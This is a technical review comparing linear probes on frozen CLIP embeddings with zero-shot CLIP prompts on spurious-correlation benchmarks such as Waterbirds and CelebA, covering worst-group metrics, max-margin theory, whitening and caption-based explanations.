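# Linear probes on frozen CLIP features compared with zero-shot CLIP on spurious-correlation benchmarks

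## The two classifiers and how reliance on context is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet and released in 2021. Two ways of classifying images with CLIP take little computation. In zero-shot classification, the user describes each class in words, and each image is assigned to the class whose description fits it best. This needs no labelled images. The other method uses a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the image network's outputs for a set of labelled images. Neither method changes the image network's weights, so the network is called a frozen encoder.

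Photographs of gulls usually contain water, so either classifier can do well on gulls by responding to the water instead of the bird. The water is then a spurious attribute, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the data but does not define the class. The bird itself is the core feature. Published results conflict on whether the fitted classifier relies on such context less than the prompted one, partly because "linear probe" and "average accuracy" mean slightly different things in different papers.

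### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built the training set by searching for image–text pairs that matched one of 500,000 queries. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, 400 million in all, and trained in batches of 32,768 pairs. The image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. A separate learned linear map for each encoder then brings the two lists to the same length, and the resulting vector is the embedding of the picture or caption.

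Training then compares every picture in the batch with every caption using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which only $N$ are real, and the loss falls as the real pairs become more similar relative to the false ones. The task amounts to choosing the right caption for each picture from the $N$ captions in the batch, and the right picture for each caption from the $N$ pictures.

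This procedure does not mark which part of an image the caption describes. When a caption mentions a gull and a harbour, encoding any feature of the image, including the harbour, lowers the loss if it helps distinguish that image from the other 32,767 in the batch.

### Two sets of weights on one vector

Write $u$ for the embedding of an image. For the zero-shot classifier, someone writes a prompt for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding $v_c$. A hat means that the vector has been scaled to length one. The prediction is

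$$\hat y_{\text{zero-shot}} = \arg\max_c \; \hat v_c^\top \hat u, \qquad \hat u = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}, \quad \hat v_c = \frac{v_c}{\lVert v_c \rVert}.$$

CLIP also divides these scores by a temperature to turn them into probabilities, but the temperature is a single positive constant, so it does not affect which class has the highest score.

The linear probe has a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class, and predicts

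$$\hat y_{\text{probe}} = \arg\max_c \; \left( w_c^\top u + b_c \right).$$

The weights come from $n$ labelled images, by minimising the average cross-entropy

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^\top u_i + b_{y_i})}{\sum_c \exp(w_c^\top u_i + b_c)},$$

which is small when the probe gives each training image's true class a high probability. Minimising the average loss over the training set is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A probe trained this way, with no information about which images have unusual backgrounds, is an ordinary probe. Most versions add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, do in their analysis of the subject. The strength of the penalty is a free choice. Radford and colleagues searched between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$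 and kept whatever did best on held-out validation data.

Set side by side, the two are nearly the same object. Radford and colleagues describe their zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no offset, whose weights the text encoder generates. Even the normalising of $u$ makes less difference than it seems to. Dividing an image's embedding by its own length divides all of that image's class scores by the same positive number, so the winner stays the same. With two classes, then, zero-shot CLIP answers "waterbird" exactly when

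$$(\hat v_{\text{water}} - \hat v_{\text{land}})^\top u > 0,$$

and the probe does so when

$$(w_{\text{water}} - w_{\text{land}})^\top u + (b_{\text{water}} - b_{\text{land}}) > 0.$$

Each classifier is one direction in the embedding space plus a threshold. If one relies on the background more than the other, the cause must be the direction or the threshold, and therefore the source of the weights, which is captions for zero-shot CLIP and task labels for the linear probe.

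Zero-shot weights come from text and a probe's weights come from training images, so a change can affect one classifier and not the other. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trains CLIP models with text encoders of different sizes. As the text encoder grows, zero-shot accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while linear probes on the same models show no such decline. The image features stayed as usable as before, but the weights made from text got worse. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration using two versions of a bird benchmark. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images in one version and in all of them in the other. The zero-shot scores are identical in both because zero-shot classification never uses the training set, which is where a probe gets all of its weights.

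Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model cannot exploit a pattern peculiar to a dataset it was not trained on, which suggests that it may be safer than a probe. But they caution that it can still exploit spurious correlations that the pre-training data and the test data share. For example, gulls also tend to appear near water in images on the internet. They also point out that a class name specifies a concept directly, whereas a handful of labelled images fits many hypotheses because a single image contains many visual concepts. On 20 datasets, their zero-shot classifier matched the average accuracy of a probe trained on four labelled examples per class.

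For CLIP models whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer, Radford and colleagues fitted their probes to the features just before the linear map into the shared space. The zero-shot classifier is still linear in those features, because a linear map followed by a dot product is another dot product, but the probe can also use directions that the map may have discarded. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, instead fitted their probes to the embedding $u$ and left out the offset, which makes the comparison cleaner. They also tried several prompt templates before choosing one for each task, so their zero-shot classifier involved some tuning.

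### Groups and the two standard benchmarks

The vocabulary for measuring reliance on context comes largely from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, and a group is the set of all examples that share one combination of the two. Two labels and two attribute values make four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the usual correlation breaks, are the minority groups. If $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, then

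$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{robustness gap} = \text{average accuracy} - \min_g \text{acc}_g.$$

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasting them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

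CelebA, the other standard benchmark, consists of real photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset annotates it, and the rare combination is the blond man. Nobody can paste together more blond men, so its test set is as skewed as its training set. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a method for finding groups automatically, gives all the counts:

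| Benchmark | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond, man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
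| CelebA | blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond, man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

These figures match those of Sagawa and colleagues, who report 4,795 training images for Waterbirds, with 56 in the smallest group, and 162,770 for CelebA, with 1,387 in the smallest group. Later papers differ slightly. Holstege and colleagues, for example, list 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, with the same total and the same minority groups. Twelve images have changed class, too few to change any score noticeably.

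The errors in the Waterbirds labels are more serious. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script matches species names as substrings, and "tern" occurs inside "Western", so the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, are labelled "waterbird". Matching whole words lowers the share of waterbirds from the 22.6% in the counts above to 21.1%, so roughly one "waterbird" in fifteen is a landbird. *MaskTune* (2022) had already reported and corrected mislabelled landbirds and background scenes that contained birds of their own.

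The label errors probably hurt zero-shot CLIP more than the probe. Zero-shot CLIP is marked wrong when it correctly classifies a meadowlark as a landbird, whereas a probe can learn from its training labels to call meadowlarks waterbirds. If the errors are spread evenly over the splits, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the waterbird groups. This would lower a near-perfect zero-shot score by several points, but it matters little when the scores being compared are 30 or 40%.

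The two benchmarks also differ in correlation strength, the share of training examples in which the attribute agrees with the label. On Waterbirds it is 95%, so the background alone predicts the label very well. On CelebA it is only 55%, counting blond women and non-blond men as agreeing. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, but so are 52% of the people who are not blond, and only 24% of women are blond. The best classifier that uses only gender would always answer "not blond" and be right for 85% of the training images. Gender can help decide uncertain cases on CelebA, but it cannot substitute for hair colour as the background can substitute for the bird on Waterbirds. A classifier may therefore do badly on blond men partly because blond hair is the rarer class, which also lowers accuracy on blond women.

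### What the averages conceal

Suppose a classifier gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 75% of landbirds on water, 36% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. What is its average accuracy? Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, on the grounds that their balanced test set no longer resembles the data that the classifier was meant for. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same convention. The calculation is

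$$\frac{3498 \times 99 + 184 \times 75 + 56 \times 36 + 1057 \times 95}{4795} \approx 96.5.$$

Someone who simply counts correct answers on the test set gets a different number, and someone who gives the four groups equal weight gets a third:

| How the average weights the groups | Average accuracy | Worst group | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| by share of the training set | 96.5% | 36% | 60.5 points |
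| by number of test images | 82.2% | 36% | 46.2 points |
| equally | 76.3% | 36% | 40.3 points |

The classifier is the same in every row. Robustness gaps from different papers therefore cannot be compared until it is clear that the papers used the same weights, but worst-group accuracies can be compared without this check.

An average of 96.5% is only 1.5 points above what a classifier would get by ignoring the bird and answering from the background. That classifier would be right on every majority example and wrong on every minority one, for an average of 95.0% when groups are weighted by their training shares. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so raising their accuracy from 36% to 100% would lift the weighted average by only three quarters of a point. ERM also gives this group little weight, because its images supply only 56 of the 4,795 terms in the loss. The accuracies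 in this example are invented, but real results show the same pattern. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, without CLIP, it averaged 97.3% on the test set but only 60.0% on its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy does not show why the worst group is bad. A second classifier might have 99% accuracy on landbirds on land, 97% on landbirds on water, 40% on waterbirds on land and 44% on waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy of 40% is close to the first classifier's 36%, but moving a bird to the other background changes its accuracy by at most 4 points, compared with 24 points on landbirds and 59 on waterbirds for the first classifier. The second classifier's low accuracy on waterbirds comes mostly from a threshold that favours "landbird", rather than from the background. This matters for comparing probes with prompts because zero-shot CLIP has its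 threshold fixed at zero, while a probe with an offset fits its own. Where a paper reports all four group accuracies, the difference between backgrounds within a class is better evidence of reliance on context than worst-group accuracy, but many papers report only the minimum.

Group labels can also influence a probe through the choice of settings. Zhang and Ré train their probes without group labels but choose the settings on a validation set that they assume has them. For several reweighting methods, *Just Train Twice* (2021) found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker weight penalty and longer training than tuning for worst-group accuracy did. Those methods train whole networks, so the finding may not carry over to probes in detail, but a probe selected for its worst-group score has still had some help from group labels, unlike one selected for its average score.

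Accuracy estimates are less precise for smaller groups. An accuracy of 36% on the 642 Waterbirds test images of waterbirds on land has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If Sagawa and colleagues had left the test set as skewed as the training set, it would have held about 68 such images, and the standard error would have been near 6 points. The CelebA test set was not rebalanced in this way. Its 180 images of blond men give a standard error of up to 3.7 points, so a difference of four or five points between a probe and a prompt on that group is weak evidence unless it recurs across several encoders.

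## Theory: why a fitted head and a text prompt can each rely on the background

Each classifier is one direction in the embedding space plus a threshold, so a theory of why it relies on the background has to explain how the background affects that direction. The probe's direction depends on how logistic regression arrives at one of the many directions that fit the training images, while zero-shot CLIP's depends on which captions accompanied which images during pre-training.

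### How a weak penalty leads to the widest margin

Let $y_i$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and leave out the offset. The probe then has a single weight vector $w$. The margin of training image $i$ is $m_i = y_i w^\top u_i$, which is positive when the probe classifies the image correctly. The penalised loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{-m_i}\right) + \tau \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

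The data are linearly separable if some $w$ makes every margin positive. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every margin and lowers every term of the sum, so without the penalty there is no best $w$ of finite length. The penalty stops this growth, and a weaker penalty stops it later. Once the margins are large, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, and the smallest margin dominates the sum. An image with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with margin 20. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the best is therefore the one whose smallest margin is largest. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the direction of $w$ approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which is the solution of

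$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i w^\top u_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with no penalty converges to the same direction. Convergence is very slow, and the direction keeps changing long after the loss has become tiny, so a probe whose training is stopped early can still be some way from the limit.

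Weighting the examples does not change the classifier in this limit. A weight multiplies $e^{-m_i}$ by a constant, which a slightly larger margin cancels once the margins are large. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use this fact to treat ordinary and group-weighted logistic regression as the same classifier whenever the data are separable. Deleting examples can change the classifier because it removes constraints.

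CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 coordinates, too few to fit arbitrary labels on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. Whether the classes are linearly separable there depends on how well the features distinguish the birds. On the 162,770 images of CelebA, linear separability is very unlikely. An account of the probe therefore also has to cover fits with a fixed penalty on data that are not linearly separable.

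### Why high-variance directions are cheap

Holstege and colleagues supply an argument that covers both cases. Centre the embeddings, and let $\lambda_k$ be their variance along the $k$-th principal direction. Whitening rescales each of these directions to variance 1, which turns $u$ into a new vector $z$. If $v_k$ is the component of $w$ along direction $k$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, the scores stay the same and the squared length becomes a weighted sum:

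$$w^\top u = v^\top z, \qquad \lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Here $v_k$ measures how far direction $k$ moves the scores across the dataset. Moving them by a given amount along a direction with variance 25 adds 1/25 as much to the sum as moving them by the same amount along a direction with variance 1. The max-margin classifier minimises this sum, and a probe with a fixed penalty minimises its average loss plus $\tau$ times the sum. Both therefore favour high-variance directions, whether or not the data are separable.

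This hurts on Waterbirds only if the background varies more than the bird does in the embeddings. That is plausible, since the background fills most of each image and every image contains a bird, but it depends on the encoder and the dataset and does not follow from the algebra.

### A worked example

A small example shows how a fitted head can rely on context even when the core feature always matches the label. It simplifies the synthetic data of Holstege and colleagues, who generate 1,000 training examples with a context feature on five times the scale of the core feature. Here, each example has a core feature equal to its label, $\pm 1$, and a context feature of $\pm 5$ that usually has the same sign. Each example also has a noise vector with squared length 400, and the noise vectors of different examples are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors in high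 dimensions.

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1. Every margin is then exactly 1, and the squared norm is 1.

A classifier that uses only the context needs a weight of just 0.2, because $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. This costs $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and gives every majority example a margin of 1. Each minority example has a margin of $-1$ and needs another 2 from somewhere. The classifier can get it by adding a small multiple of that example's own noise vector to its weights, which changes the score of that example and no other. This is what "memorising" an example means here. The multiple must be $2/400$, and its squared length is $(2/400)^2 \times 400 = 0.01$. With $m$ minority examples, the total is

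$$0.04 + 0.01\,m,$$

which is below 1 as long as $m$ is less than 96. At Waterbirds' correlation strength of 95%, 1,000 examples would include only 50 exceptions, and the context-only solution would cost 0.54.

The true optimum mixes the two, because a little of each feature is cheaper than a lot of one. Under the same assumptions it has an exact solution:

| Correlation strength | Exceptions among 1,000 | Score from core | Score from context | New image, usual context | New image, unusual context |
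|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A negative score in the last column means that the classifier gets new exceptions wrong, even though it classifies all the training exceptions correctly. This happens when there are fewer than about 86 exceptions. At 90%, the two features nearly cancel on an unusual image, so a little noise determines the prediction. The core feature in this example is perfect, so a classifier that used it alone would make no errors in any of these cases. Fitting produces a mixture of the two features instead only because the mixture has a shorter weight vector.

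Sagawa and colleagues analyse a case in which context is easier to rely on for another reason. Their two features have the same scale, but the core feature is noisier. A core-only classifier therefore makes mistakes in every group and has to memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ examples, whereas a context-only classifier still memorises only the minority. They prove that the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group when the correlation is strong enough (exceptions make up at most one example in 2,001) and there are enough noise dimensions.

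They also tested a model similar to a linear probe on Waterbirds. They passed the images through a fixed ResNet-18, randomly projected its features onto between 1 and 10,000 new ones, and fitted unpenalised logistic regression with equal weight on each group. With 90 features, the model could not separate the training data, and its worst-group test error was 26.6%. Once there were enough features for zero training error, the worst-group test error was at least 42.4%. The encoder was not CLIP, but the experiment shows that a linear classifier on frozen features can fit this benchmark's training data by memorising examples.

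### Context helps even when nothing is memorised

Memorising is only part of the explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error in unweighted models of every size. Using the background would still lower the average loss of a probe with unlimited data and no room to memorise.

Suppose the core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ is normally distributed around the label with standard deviation 1, and the context $a = \pm 1$ agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the image shows a waterbird are

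$$2\,x_{\text{core}} + a \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is linear in the two features, so logistic regression finds it. At $p = 0.95$ the weight on context is $\log 19$, or about 2.9. The resulting classifier is right on 96% of data with the training correlation, compared with 84% for one that uses only the core feature, but it is right on only 32% of the minority examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version of this for regression: a trade-off between the test loss on data like the training data and a covariance that measures how closely the output follows the spurious feature.

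The probe can therefore rely on context for two separate reasons. The first is geometric and depends on the scale of the features and the strength of the penalty. The second is statistical and would remain after any change of scale.

### Whitening the embeddings first

If unequal variances let the probe use context with a smaller weight penalty, equalising them should help. Holstege and colleagues propose fitting the probe to the whitened vectors $z$, so that the penalty becomes $\lVert v \rVert^2$ and no longer favours high-variance directions. The method uses no group labels and takes little computation. In practice, however, whitening enormously inflates directions with almost no variance. This problem is worst when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, and Holstege and colleagues reduce it by using a covariance estimate that corrects each eigenvalue separately.

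They prove what the whitened max-margin classifier converges to on their synthetic data as the number of examples and the larger number of noise dimensions grow together. With a correlation strength of 90%, a context scale of 5, and noise of standard deviation 0.1 on both the core feature and the unscaled context, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the context about 0.02. In the simplified example above, which did not use whitening, the contributions were 0.48 and 0.41.

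These limits are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the label on the two features. The features' scale does not affect their contributions to the regression's prediction, but their precision does. If the core feature had noise of standard deviation 1 instead of 0.1, its contribution would be 0.27 and the context's would be 0.58. Whitening therefore removes the geometric reason for relying on the background, which is scale, but not the statistical reason, which is precision.

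The tests used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which negation words correlate with the label "contradiction". On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising each coordinate separately. The gain on CelebA was also statistically significant, but the difference on MultiNLI was not. The classifiers fitted without whitening pointed along the directions of largest variance, as the theory predicts. Whitening also moved the MultiNLI classifier towards lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed, possibly because negation is not a high-variance feature or because the task requires it.

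Holstege and colleagues also added whitening to three existing corrections. Deep Feature Reweighting fits probes to samples with equal numbers from each group. Automatic Feature Reweighting gives more weight to examples the original network did badly on. NeuronTune deletes coordinates that are large when the network makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, whitening improved worst-group accuracy for the first two. On the other benchmarks, it made no significant difference to any of the three, except that NeuronTune lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

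None of the encoders was CLIP, and all had been fine-tuned on the benchmark. Most of the image results come from a ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs on the biased labels, and a Vision Transformer fine-tuned the same way gave similar results. This training may enlarge the background directions, since the background predicts the labels. CLIP was not trained on these labels, so its background directions could be relatively smaller, and whitening could help less.

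### When captions carry the correlation

The zero-shot classifier gets its weights from captions instead. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the captions contain the same correlation as the benchmark.

In their model, each image has a label $y = \pm 1$ and a context $c = \pm 1$ that agree with probability $p$. The image consists of a robust feature $x_r$, normally distributed around $y$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$, a context feature equal to $c$, and pure noise. The model has only four captions, which can be read as "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". Each caption is paired with images drawn at random from those it fits, so most images captioned "waterbird" also show water, and most captioned "water" also show a waterbird.

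An image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\omega$, both linear, then minimise the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of CLIP's loss that has an exact solution:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term rewards similarity between an image and its own caption. The second penalises scores far from zero, averaged over images and captions drawn independently. Under constraints on the size and overlap of the features, the best text encoder with $k$ dimensions uses the $k$ leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries measure how much the images for each pair of captions overlap. An entry is 1 for a caption paired with itself, $p$ for a bird and its usual background, $1-p$ for a bird and the other background, and 0 for the two birds or the two backgrounds.

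The leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2, has the same value for all four captions, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next, with eigenvalue $2p$, separates waterbird and water from land and landbird. A two-dimensional embedding can hold only these two eigenvectors, so "waterbird" and "water" get exactly the same text vector. This is half of Setlur and colleagues' theorem on optimal encoders. The other half concerns the image encoder, whose shared feature puts more weight on context as the robust feature becomes noisier.

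Their second theorem shows that when the robust feature is noisy enough, zero-shot classification with the label prompts does worse than chance on images whose context disagrees with the label, even with unlimited pre-training data, while the context prompts do well on every group. For $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, the shared image feature gives context about twice the weight of the robust feature. The score of a waterbird on land is then proportional to $x_r - 2$. The label prompts classify the bird correctly only when this score is positive, which requires $x_r$ to be more than one standard deviation above its mean and happens 16% of the time. The "water" and "land" prompts use the same score, so they identify the background of these images correctly 84% of the time.

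This result depends partly on the embedding having only two dimensions. The next eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue $2(1-p)$, distinguishes the bird from its background, and an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, like CLIP's, can also represent it. At $p = 0.95$, however, its eigenvalue is 0.1, against 1.9 for the shared direction, so learning it lowers the loss far less. In real CLIP models, the text vectors are therefore more likely to overlap heavily than to coincide.

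In this model, the image encoder loses less information than the text encoder. Its two features are different mixtures of $x_r$ and the context, so a linear classifier can recover $x_r$ from them. A probe could therefore repair the failure if its training data favors recovering $x_r$.

### Tests of the caption theory on CLIP

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory by asking CLIP about the background as well as the bird. With the ViT-L/14 model they got these accuracies:

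| What the prompts describe | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label | 59.4% | 92.0% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| label, with an instruction to ignore the context | 61.4% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| label and context together | 57.4% | 88.2% | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| context | 90.6% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |

The background prompts worked well in every group, as predicted. The same paper proposes a correction, Prompting for Robustness, that uses predictions from such prompts in place of human group labels. Naming the context in the label prompt hardly helped. The authors judge that telling the model to ignore the context did not help substantively either, though the worst group on CelebA gained nine points. They describe the CelebA task as predicting gender with hair colour as the spurious attribute, which reverses the usual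 setup, so the CelebA columns may not be comparable with other results.

The Waterbirds results rule out the theorem's literal conclusion. If "waterbird" and "water" had the same text vector, the two pairs of prompts would give the same answer for every image. The background prompts are right at least 90.6% of the time in each group, so the label prompts would be right on fewer than 10% of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They are actually right on at least 59.4%, so CLIP's text vectors must differ in some direction that carries information about the bird.

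The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a lake is easier to tell from a bamboo forest than a waterbird is from a landbird. The mislabelled meadowlarks also lower the label scores without affecting the background scores. High accuracy on the background shows that CLIP encodes it, as the theory requires, but not that the label prompts use it. Comparing the bird prompts with photographs of empty scenes tests that more directly.

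In their second test, they measured the effect of scale by comparing ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models with varying amounts of pre-training data. With better models, the robustness gap shrank for background prompts but stayed the same or widened for label prompts. Probes trained on the same encoders to minimise worst-group loss improved with scale. Better encoders therefore made the bird easier to recover, but this did not narrow the gap for label prompts.

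A much larger survey gives a similar result for model size but a different one for data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured the zero-shot accuracy of 194 models on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the Vision Transformer differed, larger models on average gained 2.6 points on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, but lost 0.6 points in the worst group on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results are erratic. One series of models goes from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as size increases, and the average decline comes from 12 gains and 13 losses.

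By contrast, models pre-trained on more data tended to have better worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on a curated dataset averaged 25 points higher on UrbanCars than models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different architectures, so part of it may have another cause. If captions cause the problem, better data should help more than a bigger encoder, so these results favour the caption theory, at least in outline.

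*From What to How* (2025) suggests the opposite about model size. It measures how often CLIP scores a true image of an ImageNet class above a distractor containing only something that tends to accompany the class. Larger CLIP models did consistently better, and CLIP was more robust to these distractors than linear classifiers were. This measure depends only on the ranking of scores, whereas worst-group accuracy also depends on the threshold between two prompts. A larger model could rank images better and still have a badly placed threshold, which might also explain the erratic UrbanCars results.

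### When captions describe the details

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, use similar mathematics but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that zero-shot CLIP is often more robust than supervised classifiers on unfamiliar data because it learns from captions that describe individual images in detail.

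Their first data model has a core feature distributed around the label with variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ and a much less noisy context feature. Each caption contains the exact values of both features, as if it described this particular cow on this particular grass. For a linearised contrastive loss they show that the similarity between an image with features $s$ and a text with features $s'$ is approximately $s^\top C s'$, where $C$ is the covariance between image features and caption features:

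$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 & 2p - 1 \\ 2p - 1 & 1 + \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The prompt for class $y$ has the core value $y$ and the context value 0. The score for the positive class is then $(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,s_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,s_{\text{spu}}$. Variation in the core feature increases that feature's weight, because representing how cows look helps the encoder distinguish one cow from another, which lowers the training loss. As the correlation approaches perfect, with $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, zero-shot accuracy is 69% on examples where the correlation fails and at least 81% overall when context is independent of the label. No classifier could exceed 85%. For supervised learning, accuracy on examples where the correlation fails is at most one third, by the max-margin theorem of Sagawa and colleagues.

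Holstege and colleagues find that supervised fits lean towards high-variance features, while Xue and colleagues find that they avoid them, but the two papers mean different kinds of variance. In Holstege and colleagues' whitening argument, the context varies a lot because its two values are far apart, so the fit can use it with a small weight. In Xue and colleagues' contrastive argument, the core feature varies a lot within each class, which makes it unreliable and leaves more examples to memorise.

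A second mechanism involves other classes. Suppose that trees in pictures labelled "tree" are always green, but that bare trees appear behind wolves and ski slopes. A supervised classifier doesn't learn from the label "wolf" that trees can be bare, but a model trained on captions can learn this when the caption mentions the trees. The formal version has $2m$ classes and a context feature $\alpha$ times as large as the core feature. Both features also appear in other classes, independently of each other and at a fraction $\beta$ of full size. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, supervised accuracy is below 60%, while zero-shot accuracy reaches 100%, but only if $m$ exceeds about 1,790 (roughly 3,600 classes). The captions must also mention the incidental features often enough. With 10,000 classes the threshold is about 36% of the time, and below it zero-shot accuracy is at most 50%.

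The experiments support the role of caption detail more clearly than the size of contrastive training's advantage. Xue and colleagues put handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds that matched the class in 99.5% of training images, and used short numerical vectors as captions. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training when the captions specified the digit's variant, but not when they gave only a broad category. Describing the shade of the background made little difference. They then trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two sets of real captioned photographs, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models were more robust for a given accuracy on ordinary data, but their ordinary accuracy was lower, so the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on the altered images. Replacing the captions with class labels made the contrastive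 models less robust.

Xue and colleagues also state that a linear classifier fitted to the learned features would lose the benefit, because fitting it is supervised learning. Their theorems do not fully establish this. The supervised bound assumes at least as many input dimensions as examples, which gives the classifier ample room to memorise, and a probe on CLIP features has much less room. The statistical argument from Bayes' rule supports the claim without relying on memorisation, but it applies only when the probe's training data contain the correlation.

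### Where the theories disagree, and what they predict

The two accounts of zero-shot classification can be applied to the same images. Take a context feature of $\pm 1$, a core feature with standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 95% both in the captions and in the probe's training set. The expected accuracy on examples with the unusual context is then:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the exceptions |
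|---|---|
| core feature alone | 84% |
| zero-shot, captions with full detail (Xue and colleagues) | 71% |
| zero-shot, captions with only a category word (Xue and colleagues) | 54% |
| ordinary probe with unlimited data | 32% |
| zero-shot, one caption for label or context (Setlur and colleagues) | 16% |

Much of the range comes from what the captions contain. Web captions probably lie in between, since some describe a bird closely and many give only a species or a place. The results also depend on the prompt. Xue and colleagues assume a prompt with no trace of the background, whereas Setlur and colleagues assume that the label text takes its meaning from pictures that mostly show the usual background. The size of the context feature is also an assumption. If it were five times as large in the first model of Xue and colleagues, as in the worked example for the probe, its contribution to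 the zero-shot score would be 25 times as large, and the classifier would get nearly every exception wrong.

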